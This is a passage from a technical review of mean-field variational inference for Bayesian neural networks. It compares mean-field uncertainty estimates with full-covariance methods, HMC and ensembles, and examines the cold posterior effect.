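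Blier and Ollivier named three possible causes of the gap. The optimiser may have failed to find the best Gaussian, the best Gaussian may have been far from the posterior, or even the exact posterior may have given a longer code than ordinary training. They doubted that the prior was a key factor, since Gaussian priors with different variances gave similar results. Their experiment can't distinguish between the three causes, but the wide-network results show that the best Gaussian can be very far from the posterior.

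The tendency to return to the prior was useful in another test. Blier and Ollivier replaced the MNIST labels with random ones, which no network can predict from the images. Ordinary training memorised them. Variational training left no information in the weights and needed as many bits to encode the labels as random guessing, which is the correct result. With the true labels, about half of the description length was information in the weights. The complexity cost therefore prevents memorisation, but it also prevents some useful learning.

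The idea that good networks compress their training data has held up better than the mean-field code. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) take the length of the prequential code and subtract the number of bits the final trained network would need to encode the same labels. They prove that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is an upper limit on a form of description length for the trained weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the difference had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. Shaw and colleagues prove that variational codes with ideal compression in the long run exist for Transformers, but their experiment showed that training may not find a good one.

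## Did treating weights as independent spoil the uncertainty estimates?

A mean-field Gaussian can't represent one weight compensating for another. The effect of assuming independence on uncertainty is easiest to see in a linear model, where the mean-field means are exactly right and only the variances are wrong. In a network, the assumption can also distort the central predictions.

### Narrow weights

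Suppose the exact posterior for two weights is a Gaussian in which each weight has variance 1 and their correlation $\rho$ is 0.95. The best independent Gaussian gives each weight the variance

$$\frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}}=1-\rho^2=0.0975,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the exact covariance matrix. The standard deviation is therefore 0.31 instead of 1. This is how far one weight can vary while the other stays fixed. Under the exact posterior each weight can move much further, because the other moves with it.

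The shrinkage comes from the direction of the KL divergence. Variational inference minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which is an average over weights drawn from the approximation $q$. If $q$ kept the correct variances of 1, its samples would often include pairs such as $(1,-1)$, which are extremely improbable under the exact posterior, and the divergence would be 8.1 nats. Shrinking the variances to 0.0975 avoids those pairs and reduces the divergence to 1.2 nats, even though $q$ then misses most of the weights that are probable under the exact posterior. For $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, the two figures swap, and the Gaussian with variances of 1 is the best choice. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), a comparison of methods for penalised regression, describes the same shrinkage and notes that it gets worse as correlations grow.

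### Wide predictions near the data

A narrow distribution over the weights can still give wide predictions, as the earlier example of two compensating weights showed. With a correlation of 0.95, the mean-field variance is 20 times too small for the sum of the weights but nearly twice too large for their difference. Such a posterior arises when the training data constrain the difference much more tightly than the sum, so the mean-field Gaussian overestimates uncertainty for familiar inputs and underestimates it for unfamiliar ones.

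Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, proved that for linear regression with a known noise level and a prior that has the same variance in every direction, the mean-field predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never smaller than the exact one. They also showed that the two kinds of error are linked, because the ratios of mean-field to exact variance along the posterior's principal axes always average 1. In the example above, the ratios are 0.05 and 1.95.

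With many weights, the ratio can be very large in one direction. Suppose all the training inputs lie along a diagonal direction, the prior variance is 1, and the data reduce the exact variance in that direction to 0.01. The mean-field variance there is 0.02 with two weights but 0.91 with 1,024, so the predictions hardly reflect the data. Wide mean-field networks can revert to their prior in a similar way.

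This helps to reconcile two seemingly conflicting descriptions of variational networks. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* says that mean-field Gaussians tend to underestimate posterior uncertainty, though their uncertainty estimates are often good enough in practice. *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) says that variational predictions tend to be more uncertain than those from HMC, and often do not become less certain where data are sparse. Both can be right because the first describes uncertainty in the weights, while the second describes uncertainty in the predictions.

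Rescaling the variances doesn't solve the problem. Odgers and colleagues multiplied all the mean-field variances by a constant and found the value that best matched the exact predictions on several real regression datasets, using a model that was linear in 500 fixed features. The best constant was below 1 for inputs like the training data, but it was always higher for unfamiliar inputs, and often above 1. Their evidence for neural networks is preliminary. On data from a sine curve, a network with 512 units per layer had much wider error bars around the data than one with 16.

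### A gap between two clusters

If the training data form two separate clusters, many functions fit both clusters but disagree in the gap, so a good predictive distribution should be more uncertain there. *‘In-Between’ Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* tested this on noisy points from a sine wave, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. HMC gave narrow error bars at the clusters and wide ones between them. The mean-field error bars were about the same width in both places. Those from a full-covariance Gaussian did widen in the gap, though they were slightly too wide at the clusters. All the methods used the same kind of network, so the mean-field error bars failed to widen because of the approximation rather than the model.

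A small example shows why correlations matter. Take three ReLU units with outputs $\max(0,x+1)$, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,x-1)$, and suppose there are training clusters at $x=-1$ and $x=1$. Adding any multiple of $(1,-2,1)$ to the three outgoing weights changes the function only between the clusters. The table shows the output variance when the weights vary together in this way, and when they have the same variances but are independent:

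| Outgoing weights | Variance at $x=-1$ | Variance at $x=0$ | Variance at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying together | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 8 |

When the weights are independent, giving them enough noise to express uncertainty in the gap between the clusters ruins the fit at one of the clusters. Training therefore reduces the noise, which also removes the uncertainty in the gap.

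### What the theorem covers

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, turned this into a theorem. It applies to fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and an independent Gaussian for every weight and bias. Let $r$ be a point on the straight line between inputs $p$ and $q$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)]\le\mathrm{Var}[f(p)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

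if either of these conditions holds:

- The line passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$ are.
- The line is parallel to one of the input axes and crosses the plane where that input is zero, and $r$ is closer to that plane than both $p$ and $q$ are.

If the network's output has a standard deviation of 0.1 at inputs of $-1$ and 1, its standard deviation can't exceed 0.14 anywhere between them. This bound applies to every mean-field Gaussian, so changing the prior, optimiser or training objective can't remove it. If the data clusters are at 1 and 3, however, the theorem gives no bound for the gap between them. Researchers often shift their data to have a mean of zero, which puts the origin in the middle of the data. Foong and colleagues also found too little uncertainty along lines that the theorem doesn't cover.

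Part of the proof is short. If we fix the incoming weights, the output variance is

$$\sum_i\mathrm{Var}[v_i]\,\max(0,a_i(x))^2+\mathrm{Var}[b],$$

where $v_i$ is a unit's outgoing weight, $a_i(x)$ its total input and $b$ the output bias. Each term is flat and then curves upwards, so the sum is convex and can't have a peak between two low points. Correlations would add terms that can be negative, which is how the weights in the example cancel at the clusters. The harder part of the proof deals with random incoming weights. Foong and colleagues also proved that the variance under MC dropout is convex for the same kind of network, as long as dropout doesn't remove inputs.

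The theorem doesn't cover any of the early methods as their inventors first used them. Hinton and van Camp's network had one hidden layer and independent Gaussians, but its units were S-shaped. Barber and Bishop also used S-shaped units, and their main method modelled correlations between weights. Graves's speech network had many layers. The theorem does cover PBP with one hidden layer, because PBP uses ReLU units and independent Gaussians, and it would cover Graves's method on any ReLU network with one hidden layer. For S-shaped units, the tanh experiment suggests that Hinton and van Camp's 1993 method would have had the same weakness. Units that respond only near a learned centre, like those in Barber and Schottky's radial basis networks, may avoid it because changing one unit's weight doesn't disturb the fit elsewhere.

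### Gaps in real data

The standard regression benchmark can't reveal this problem, because its random test cases come from the same regions as the training data. *‘In-Between’ Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* therefore used a second kind of split, which sorts the cases by one input and holds out the middle third for testing. The table gives test log-likelihoods for networks with 50 tanh units, averaged over the splits:

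| Method | Boston, random | Boston, gap | Energy, random | Energy, gap | Naval, random | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single most probable weights | −2.69 | −2.90 | −1.12 | −104.5 | 5.48 | −260.3 |
| Mean-field | −2.61 | −2.88 | −0.82 | −100.2 | 5.79 | −385.3 |
| Full covariance | −2.77 | −2.92 | −1.76 | −9.2 | 3.37 | 2.2 |
| Laplace with linearised output | −2.57 | −2.79 | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |

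On the energy and naval gaps, the mean-field network was about as badly overconfident as a network with no weight uncertainty. The average for energy is imprecise, with a standard error of 59, but the naval result is clear. On the other seven datasets, no method failed this badly. The full-covariance Gaussian had the worst scores on the random splits, probably because it was hard to optimise, but it avoided the worst failures on the gaps. The best all-round method was the Laplace approximation from the 1990s, combined with the linear approximation Bishop had described for the network's output.

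### Two hidden layers

The restriction disappears in a network with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that, over any bounded and closed region of inputs, a mean-field Gaussian can then come arbitrarily close to any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function at once. Their construction works as follows:

1. Make the weights in the first two layers almost exact, so that the hidden units barely vary.
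2. With a wide enough first layer, choose those weights so that one unit in the second layer outputs the desired mean, up to a constant, and another outputs the square root of the desired variance.
3. Give the first of these units an outgoing weight of almost exactly 1, and give the second an outgoing weight drawn from $N(0,1)$.

The theorem shows that suitable Gaussians exist, but it does not show that training will find them. The construction requires almost every weight to be very precise, which makes the complexity penalty enormous.

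In experiments by Foong and colleagues, training didn't find approximations with the right uncertainty between clusters of data. Their reference was the exact Gaussian process predictions for an infinitely wide network, which HMC matched closely for networks with one or two hidden layers. Between two clusters, the mean-field standard deviation was often about ten times too small, while at the clusters it was somewhat too large. Adding layers didn't help. When they started training from a Gaussian that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, minimising the free energy removed it. The problem was therefore at least partly in the objective, not just the optimiser.

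They also tested whether the variances were useful for choosing training data. On the naval dataset, each model started with five cases and then added 50 more, one at a time, either at random or by choosing the input with the largest predictive variance. The table gives the RMSE at the end, on a scale where always predicting the mean scores about 1:

| Method | One hidden layer | Two | Three | Four |
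|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen by variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, chosen by variance | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

With one hidden layer, choosing inputs by their mean-field variance worked far worse than choosing them at random. This method repeatedly selected inputs at the edges of the data and ignored whole clusters near the centre. It did less harm in deeper networks, but even with four layers, using the variances gave no clear benefit.

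### Can depth replace correlations?

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argued that assuming independence matters much less in deep networks, because multiplying independent weights from successive layers can produce correlated results. For example, suppose a linear network multiplies two inputs by weights $b_1$ and $b_2$, adds them, and multiplies the total by $c$. The effective weights on the inputs are $cb_1$ and $cb_2$. If all three weights are independent with mean 1, and the variance is 0.25 for $c$ and 0.01 for $b_1$ and $b_2$, the effective weights have a correlation of 0.95. A mean-field network with a single layer of weights couldn't represent this correlation.

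Farquhar and colleagues proved that three layers of independent weights are enough to correlate every pair of effective weights in a linear network. They didn't show that every pattern of correlations is possible. A weaker version of their result holds for some nonlinear networks, within a small region of inputs.

The main theorem of Farquhar and colleagues concerns regression networks with two hidden layers. If the first layer has at least one more unit than there are input dimensions, the second has enough units, and the exact predictive distribution is smooth enough, a mean-field Gaussian can match the density of that distribution at each input as closely as desired, except with some small probability. This goes beyond the result of Foong and colleagues, which covers only the mean and variance. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the required Gaussian might have a very poor free energy,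 so variational inference might not find it.

They then looked for evidence that independence costs less as networks get deeper:

- They sampled posteriors with HMC for networks of about 1,000 weights that separated two interlocking crescents of points. Fitting a diagonal Gaussian instead of a full-covariance one lost a lot in shallow networks and much less in deep ones. They started each HMC run from a mean-field solution, however, which may have favoured regions where independence works well.
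- On a small dataset of iris flowers, a full-covariance Gaussian did better with one hidden layer, but the mean-field network matched it with two or more. Many runs failed, so the comparison uses the best 10 of 100.
- On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they fitted Gaussians to the weights that a network passed through during training. Modelling correlations made no visible difference to the log-likelihood.

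For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, they collected published results for the same type of Gaussian. Accuracy was similar with and without correlations, but including them still improved the uncertainty estimates, roughly halving the calibration error from 0.046 to 0.020 for one network and from 0.057 to 0.028 for another.

The theorems on the two sides are compatible, because one describes a limit for networks with one hidden layer and the others describe what is possible with two. The two sides disagree about what training finds. Foong and colleagues compared predictions with a close approximation to the exact posterior on small regression problems. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used classification, and for large networks they compared test performance because no exact reference was available. They agree with Foong and colleagues that mean-field inference does poorly on small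 regression tasks, but point out that the one-layer bound becomes weak with many inputs. With ten inputs, it allows the variance in the middle of a box to be 1,024 times the average at the corners.

Farquhar and colleagues trained a mean-field network with three hidden layers whose uncertainty rose in a gap in the training data, though by less than with HMC. The example, repeated in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), is a single run. They obtained it after trying different balances between the prior and the data, whereas Foong and colleagues left the objective unchanged. It shows that a deep mean-field network can have this kind of uncertainty, but not that standard variational training will usually produce it.

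The methods of the 1990s worked only with one hidden layer, so depth couldn't have made up for treating weights as independent. Graves's speech network was deep enough, but he made predictions with the mean weights and so never used its uncertainty.

### Putting the correlations back

A full-covariance Gaussian is too expensive for large networks, so later researchers looked for cheaper ways to link the weights. Louizos and Welling (2016), in *Structured and Efficient Variational Deep Learning with Matrix Gaussian Posteriors*, treated each layer's weights as a matrix, with one covariance matrix $U$ for its rows and another, $V$, for its columns. The covariance of two weights is then

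$$\mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij},W_{kl})=U_{ik}V_{jl}.$$

For a layer with 50 inputs and 50 outputs, this requires 2,550 variances and covariances instead of the 3.1 million in a full covariance matrix.

To save more computation, they made $U$ and $V$ diagonal. The covariance between any two different weights is then zero, so this part of the approximation is still a mean-field Gaussian, but with 100 variance parameters instead of 2,500. The correlations come from pseudo-data, which are a few imaginary input-output pairs that each layer also learns. The layer adjusts its predictions to agree with these pairs, and requiring several weights to reproduce the same pair makes them depend on one another.

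The matrix method's results looked much better than the 2015 figures for Graves's method. On the energy dataset, the RMSE fell from 2.65 to 0.54 and the log-likelihood rose from −2.39 to −1.06. But Louizos and Welling trained until convergence, whereas the older figures came from 40 passes over the data. *‘In-Between’ Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* gives results for thoroughly trained mean-field networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on nine of the same datasets. The matrix method and the mean-field network each had the better log-likelihood on four, and they tied on one. Longer training therefore probably explains most of the apparent gain.

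The method had a clearer advantage when data were scarce. Louizos and Welling fitted networks to 20 points from a cubic curve. A mean-field network badly underfitted and gave very wide error bars, while theirs followed the curve. On handwritten digits, the benefit was largest in small networks. With three layers of 150 units, their method's error was 1.18%, compared with about 1.42% for variational dropout. With 750 units per layer, the errors were 1.05% and 1.09%, respectively.

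Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, introduced correlations more directly. They multiplied the means of all the weights leaving unit $i$ by a shared random number $z_i$:

$$W_{ij}\sim N(z_i\mu_{ij},\,\sigma_{ij}^2).$$

If two of these means are 1, $z_i$ has variance 0.1, and each weight has a further variance of 0.01, then the two weights have a correlation of 0.91. A normalizing flow, a series of learned, reversible transformations, turns simple Gaussian noise into a more complicated distribution for the $z$ values. The distribution of the weights can then have several peaks and nonlinear dependencies, which a single Gaussian cannot have.

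The drawback is that the density of the weights no longer has a simple formula, so Louizos and Welling had to minimise an upper bound on the free energy. They also capped the weight noise to keep training away from bad solutions. They reported significant improvements over mean-field networks in both accuracy and uncertainty.

Researchers are still looking for ways to represent correlations between weights with fewer parameters. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and places distributions on their entries instead of on the weights. Weights that share a factor become correlated, much as in the argument about depth. At rank 10, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would have 20,000 random factors rather than a million random weights.

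### Small problems compared with HMC

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, compared ten methods with HMC on problems small enough to plot. In one regression task, 80 training points lay in two clusters and only two lay between them, while the test points covered the whole range evenly. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units. The table shows how often each method's 95% intervals contained the true answer, together with their average width:

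| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width | RMSE | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86% | 1.79 | 0.85 | −1.4 |
| Bayes by Backprop (mean-field) | 46% | 1.67 | 2.33 | −41.1 |
| PBP (mean-field) | 32% | 0.81 | 2.92 | −106.8 |
| Matrix Gaussian | 64% | 1.47 | 1.70 | −26.7 |
| Normalizing flow | 63% | 0.92 | 1.11 | −13.9 |
| Ensemble | 84% | 1.50 | 0.90 | −6.7 |

The mean-field intervals from Bayes by Backprop were nearly as wide on average as those from HMC, but they contained the true value about half as often. The method's central predictions were much worse, and its uncertainty didn't rise enough where the data were sparse. The matrix and flow methods had better coverage, but it was still far below HMC's. On a classification task where HMC was well suited to the data, the mean-field network's log-likelihood was −0.43, close to HMC's −0.34, while the matrix Gaussian's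 was −2.36.

Yao and colleagues also found that an inaccurate posterior can still get a good test score. In another task, PBP greatly underestimated the uncertainty in a gap in the data, but it had a better log-likelihood than HMC (−0.25 against −0.42) because its central prediction there happened to be right.

Even a full-covariance Gaussian may not be enough. When Yao and colleagues fitted one to their HMC samples for this second task, the mean and variance of its predictions were very different from HMC's. Some of the dependence between weights was evidently too complicated for pairwise correlations to describe.

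### Shifted data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested larger classifiers on inputs that increasingly differed from the training data. Their variational method was a modern mean-field one with unbiased gradients. They measured performance mainly with calibration error and the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes.

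The variational network had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on the original MNIST test images, but the best Brier score by a wide margin once the digits had been rotated or shifted a lot. It was less confident overall, and when it was confident it was more often right. It was also suitably uncertain about images of letters, which belonged to none of the classes it had learned. Some of this uncertainty may have come from underfitting, though uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs is useful whatever its source. Without an HMC reference, the results don't show that the uncertainty was close to that of the exact posterior.

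This success didn't carry over to harder problems. To use the variational method on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues had to remove batch normalisation, change the activation function, adapt the prior and search carefully for starting values. They also made only one layer in each block of the network variational. The method was hard to get working on ImageNet or on recurrent networks for text, and restricting it to the last layer made predictions on shifted images worse than those of an ordinary network. On a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, the variational method performed so poorly that they left it out of the plots. Ensembles of ordinary networks were the most reliable on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

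## Would the exact posterior have predicted better?

A variational network can predict badly because its Gaussian is far from the exact posterior. But the exact posterior may also predict badly if the model or the prior is wrong, and then a better approximation would not help. If the data really came from the assumed model and prior, no forecast could beat the exact predictive distribution on average, but real data may not meet that condition. Running near-exact inference on the same network can separate the two kinds of error. Researchers could do this for small networks in the 1990s, but for deep ones only much later and with enormous amounts of computation.

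### Small networks in the 1990s

Neal tested HMC on several real and synthetic datasets for his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*. Large networks with suitably scaled priors did well on small datasets, which supported his argument that a Bayesian doesn't need to keep the network small. Mean-field networks, by contrast, can fit worse as they get wider.

Rasmussen, in *A Practical Monte Carlo Implementation of Bayesian Learning*, compared Neal's method with four others on five regression tasks, including the Boston house prices. The full training sets had between 80 and 256 cases, and Rasmussen also trained on halves, quarters and eighths of them. The table gives the squared error divided by the variance of the test targets, as a geometric mean over all the tasks and sizes:

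| Method | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| HMC | 0.283 |
| Gaussian process | 0.304 |
| Ordinary networks with weight decay | 0.339 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.364 |
| Regression splines | 0.371 |

All three neural network methods used one hidden layer plus direct connections from input to output. The Bayesian networks did worse than ordinary training when they used the Laplace approximation, which is Gaussian, and better when they used HMC, which reduced the error by 22% relative to Laplace. This suggests that the approximation, rather than the model, caused the worse predictions. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the methods set network size differently and HMC ran for up to eight hours on the larger training sets, against about one hour for Laplace. It also did not test a variational Gaussian approximation. Rasmussen noted that no method did well on every task,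 though HMC was never far behind the best.

Neal's networks also did well in open competition. In 2003 he and Jianguo Zhang won the NIPS conference's feature selection challenge, which had drawn 1,863 entries during its development period. Their entry combined Bayesian neural networks with another Bayesian classifier and used different methods for different datasets. They also cut the inputs to a few hundred at most before training. The result shows that accurate Bayesian inference could be competitive, but it doesn't show how much HMC contributed to the win.

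### HMC against variational inference on small problems

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on five of the standard regression datasets (concrete, yacht, Boston, energy and naval), using a network with 50 hidden units that predicted both a mean and a noise level for each input. HMC matched or beat the deterministic mean-field method of Wu and colleagues on every dataset, often by a wide margin, in both error and log-likelihood. On Boston, two methods that build a distribution from the path the weights take during ordinary training had a slightly lower RMSE than HMC, but HMC had a clearly better log-likelihood than either. The rival methods' figures came from an earlier paper, so differences in tuning may account for some of the gaps.

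The earlier tests by Hernández-Lobato and Adams and by Yao and colleagues mostly agree. PBP once beat HMC by luck, so the pattern over many datasets is more informative than any one score.

### Cooling the posterior

For deep networks the first large test went against the exact posterior. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from the distribution

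$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T},$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. At $T=1$ this is the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature sharpens it, as if each observation had occurred $1/T$ times and the prior were narrower too. In the earlier example with one weight and four observations, the posterior is $N(0.8,\,0.2)$, and at $T=0.1$ it becomes $N(0.8,\,0.02)$. As $T$ approaches zero, only the most probable weights remain.

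Wenzel and colleagues used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, and a network with convolutional and recurrent layers to judge whether IMDB film reviews were positive or negative. At $T=1$ the image classifier classified about 88.2% of test images correctly, while ordinary training reached 92.2%. Cooling below $T=0.1$ improved its accuracy markedly, and at $T=0.0001$ it did better than the ordinary network. On the reviews, accuracy was about 82% at $T=1$, and the best temperatures were between roughly 0.01 and 0.2. They named this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect, and asked what use more accurate approximations would be if the true posterior predicts poorly.

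Variational researchers had been doing something similar for years by multiplying the complexity cost by a factor below 1. Wenzel and colleagues list published factors from 1/2 down to 0.00001, and say they knew of no work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at $T=1$. The two adjustments differ slightly because shrinking the complexity cost sharpens the likelihood but leaves the prior unchanged, so it also moves the mean. In the one-weight example, a factor of 0.1 gives $N(0.98,\,0.024)$.

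Their sampler was not exact. It followed gradients from minibatches, added random noise, and skipped the step in which HMC accepts or rejects each candidate. They therefore tried to rule out bad sampling:

- They checked quantities whose distribution is known when the simulation is accurate. For ResNet-20, 2 of 132 fell outside their 99% range, about as many as chance would produce.
- On small networks with artificial data drawn from the model itself, the sampler agreed closely with HMC, and both did best at $T=1$.
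- They estimated that an infinite number of samples would still leave $T=1$ behind the colder posteriors.

The prior seemed a more likely cause. A ResNet-20 with weights drawn from the standard Gaussian prior put most training images into the same few classes, which is an implausible prior belief about photographs. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and in simpler networks the effect grew with depth and width.

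### HMC on a deep network

Izmailov and colleagues then ran full HMC on nearly the same networks, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. For CIFAR-10 they kept 40,960 training images. Each sample needed 70,248 gradient evaluations over all of these images and took about an hour. They ran three chains of 290 samples and discarded the first 50 from each. In total, this took more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for the ordinary network. They suggest HMC as a good reference, not as a method for practical use.

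They compared each method's predictions with HMC's in two ways: how often both chose the same class, and how far apart their class probabilities were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Same class as HMC (%) | Distance from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 76.4 |
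| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.4 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 |

The posterior at $T=1$ clearly predicted better than ordinary training here. The mean-field Gaussian achieved about half of that improvement, and its predictions were further from HMC's than those of any method except the single network. Izmailov and colleagues had given it a favourable start by setting its means to the weights of a trained network. An ensemble, which many researchers regard as a non-Bayesian alternative, approximated the posterior's predictions better than the mean-field Gaussian did.

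The methods ranked differently on calibration. The mean-field network and the ensemble were the best calibrated on CIFAR-10, while HMC was somewhat underconfident. Good calibration therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a method is close to the posterior.

HMC did worst on the corrupted images, which had added noise, blur and similar damage. Izmailov and colleagues' explanation is that each HMC sample fits the training data less well than an ordinary trained network, and that averaging the samples makes up for this on clean images but not on corrupted ones. They reproduced the problem with a small network on handwritten digits. With heavy noise added to the test images, the ordinary network was right nearly 60% of the time and a single HMC sample only about 20%. At $T=0.001$ HMC did about as well as ordinary training. They suggest that good results on corrupted data may be a sign that an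 approximate method approximates the posterior poorly. The good results of Ovadia and colleagues' mean-field network on rotated and shifted digits therefore do not show that it was close to the exact posterior. HMC was still slightly better than an ensemble at detecting images from a different dataset.

It is uncertain how exact this reference is. Izmailov and colleagues found that the chains agreed well on most predictions, but not on all the weights. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reports that, in their samples, accuracy on some kinds of corruption differed by up to 8% between chains, much more than within a chain. The chains had apparently explored different regions, which matters most for the results on corrupted images. Even so, the organisers of a 2021 competition, described in *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), judged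 entries by how closely they matched HMC rather than by test accuracy.

### Why did cooling help?

Izmailov and colleagues blamed data augmentation for most of the effect on images. Wenzel and colleagues had trained on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each photograph, a standard practice that gives the network more varied examples. The sampler still counted each photograph once, however, so the posterior may have been wider than the evidence justified. Izmailov and colleagues reran the original code with and without augmentation, and with two ways of standardising signals inside the network:

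| Augmentation | Normalisation | Accuracy at $T=1$ (%) | Accuracy at $T=0.1$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Batch | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Yes | Filter response | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| No | Batch | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| No | Filter response | 84.3 | 80.8 |

Cooling helped by about four points with augmentation and hurt without it. Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test, which they called "slightly inconclusive", and most of the effect disappeared there too. Without augmentation or batch normalisation, their best accuracy was 87.8%, at $T=0.019$, compared with 87.1% at $T=1$, and the test log-likelihood did not improve.

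Data augmentation cannot explain why cooling helped on the film reviews, because that experiment did not use it. Inexact sampling is a more likely cause. Izmailov and colleagues ran the original code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at $T=1$, compared with the published 81%. When they used HMC, no other temperature they tried beat $T=1$ in accuracy or log-likelihood. A sampler that takes large steps and never rejects a candidate tends to spread too widely, and cooling would partly correct for that.

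Laurence Aitchison proposed label curation as another explanation. Suppose a dataset keeps an image only if three people independently give it the same label. If the network assigns that label probability $p$, the probability that all three choose it is $p^3$, but the usual likelihood uses $p$. The correct likelihood would then be the usual one cubed, which is equivalent to cooling it to $T=1/3$. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation explains only part of the effect.

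These explanations are compatible. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), Noci and colleagues reproduced the effect with each of the three factors alone. Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that the effect can persist even when the model treats augmentation in a properly Bayesian way, so miscounting the data does not fully explain augmentation's role. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves more generally that the effect occurs only if the posterior at $T=1$ underfits. This describes the symptom more precisely but does not identify its cause, since a bad prior, a miscounted dataset and a bad approximation can all cause underfitting.

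### When the approximation itself needs cooling

Mean-field inference can produce a cold posterior effect even when the model and prior are exactly right. Odgers and colleagues showed this for linear regression, where changing the temperature multiplies every mean-field variance by $T$ and does not change the means. In the earlier example whose training inputs lie along one diagonal, the mean-field variance in that direction is twice the exact one with two weights and about 91 times the exact one with 1,024. The right temperature is therefore 0.5 in the first case and about 0.01 in the second. With 1,024 weights, mean-field predictions at a temperature of 1 were much worse than those from the most probable weights alone. Setting the temperature too low harmed the predictions far less than leaving it at 1.

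Shrinking the complexity cost, as some variational papers did, may therefore have compensated for the use of independent Gaussians rather than for a fault in the exact posterior.

In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin looked for the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained on three datasets without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$, using seven approximate methods and up to four families of prior for each. The choice of prior made little difference, but the results varied greatly with the method. Two mean-field methods showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, while methods that train several networks and push their weights apart were fairly insensitive to temperature. The mean-field networks performed worst even at their best temperatures, so cooling did not fully close the gap with the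 other methods. The tuning was limited and there was no HMC reference. However, the main comparison used the same datasets and the same Gaussian prior for every method, so curated labels or a bad prior could not by themselves explain why the effect was so much stronger for some methods.

The prior may still matter more when inference is better. Fortuin and colleagues found in 2022 that heavy-tailed priors improved predictions and weakened the effect when sampling with stochastic gradients, but made little difference with mean-field inference. With HMC on the film reviews, however, Izmailov and colleagues found accuracies of 86.3% to 86.9% for three families of prior.

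### Approximation error and model error

For small networks, the limited success was mostly due to the approximation. With similar networks and priors, near-exact inference usually predicted better than either ordinary training or a Gaussian approximation, so the exact posterior was worth approximating.

For large networks, the CIFAR-10 results allow a rough division of the shortfall in accuracy between the approximation and the model and data. The mean-field network reached 86.5%, HMC 89.6%, and the ordinary network of Wenzel and colleagues, which was trained with augmentation, 92.2%. A little over half of the shortfall, about 3 points, came from the approximation. The other 2.6 points came from the model and data, mainly because Izmailov and colleagues left out augmentation, which is hard to include in a posterior. The two ordinary networks differed in other details, including the number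 of training images, so these figures are only a guide. The division does not hold for corrupted images, where the mean-field network beat HMC by 4.5 points and a closer approximation would have made its predictions worse.

None of this shows whether the exact posterior would have predicted better for Graves's speech network. The network predicted with its mean weights alone, so its error rate does not measure how well either the Gaussian or the exact posterior would have predicted.

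## Do independent Gaussian posteriors work on large networks with better optimisers?

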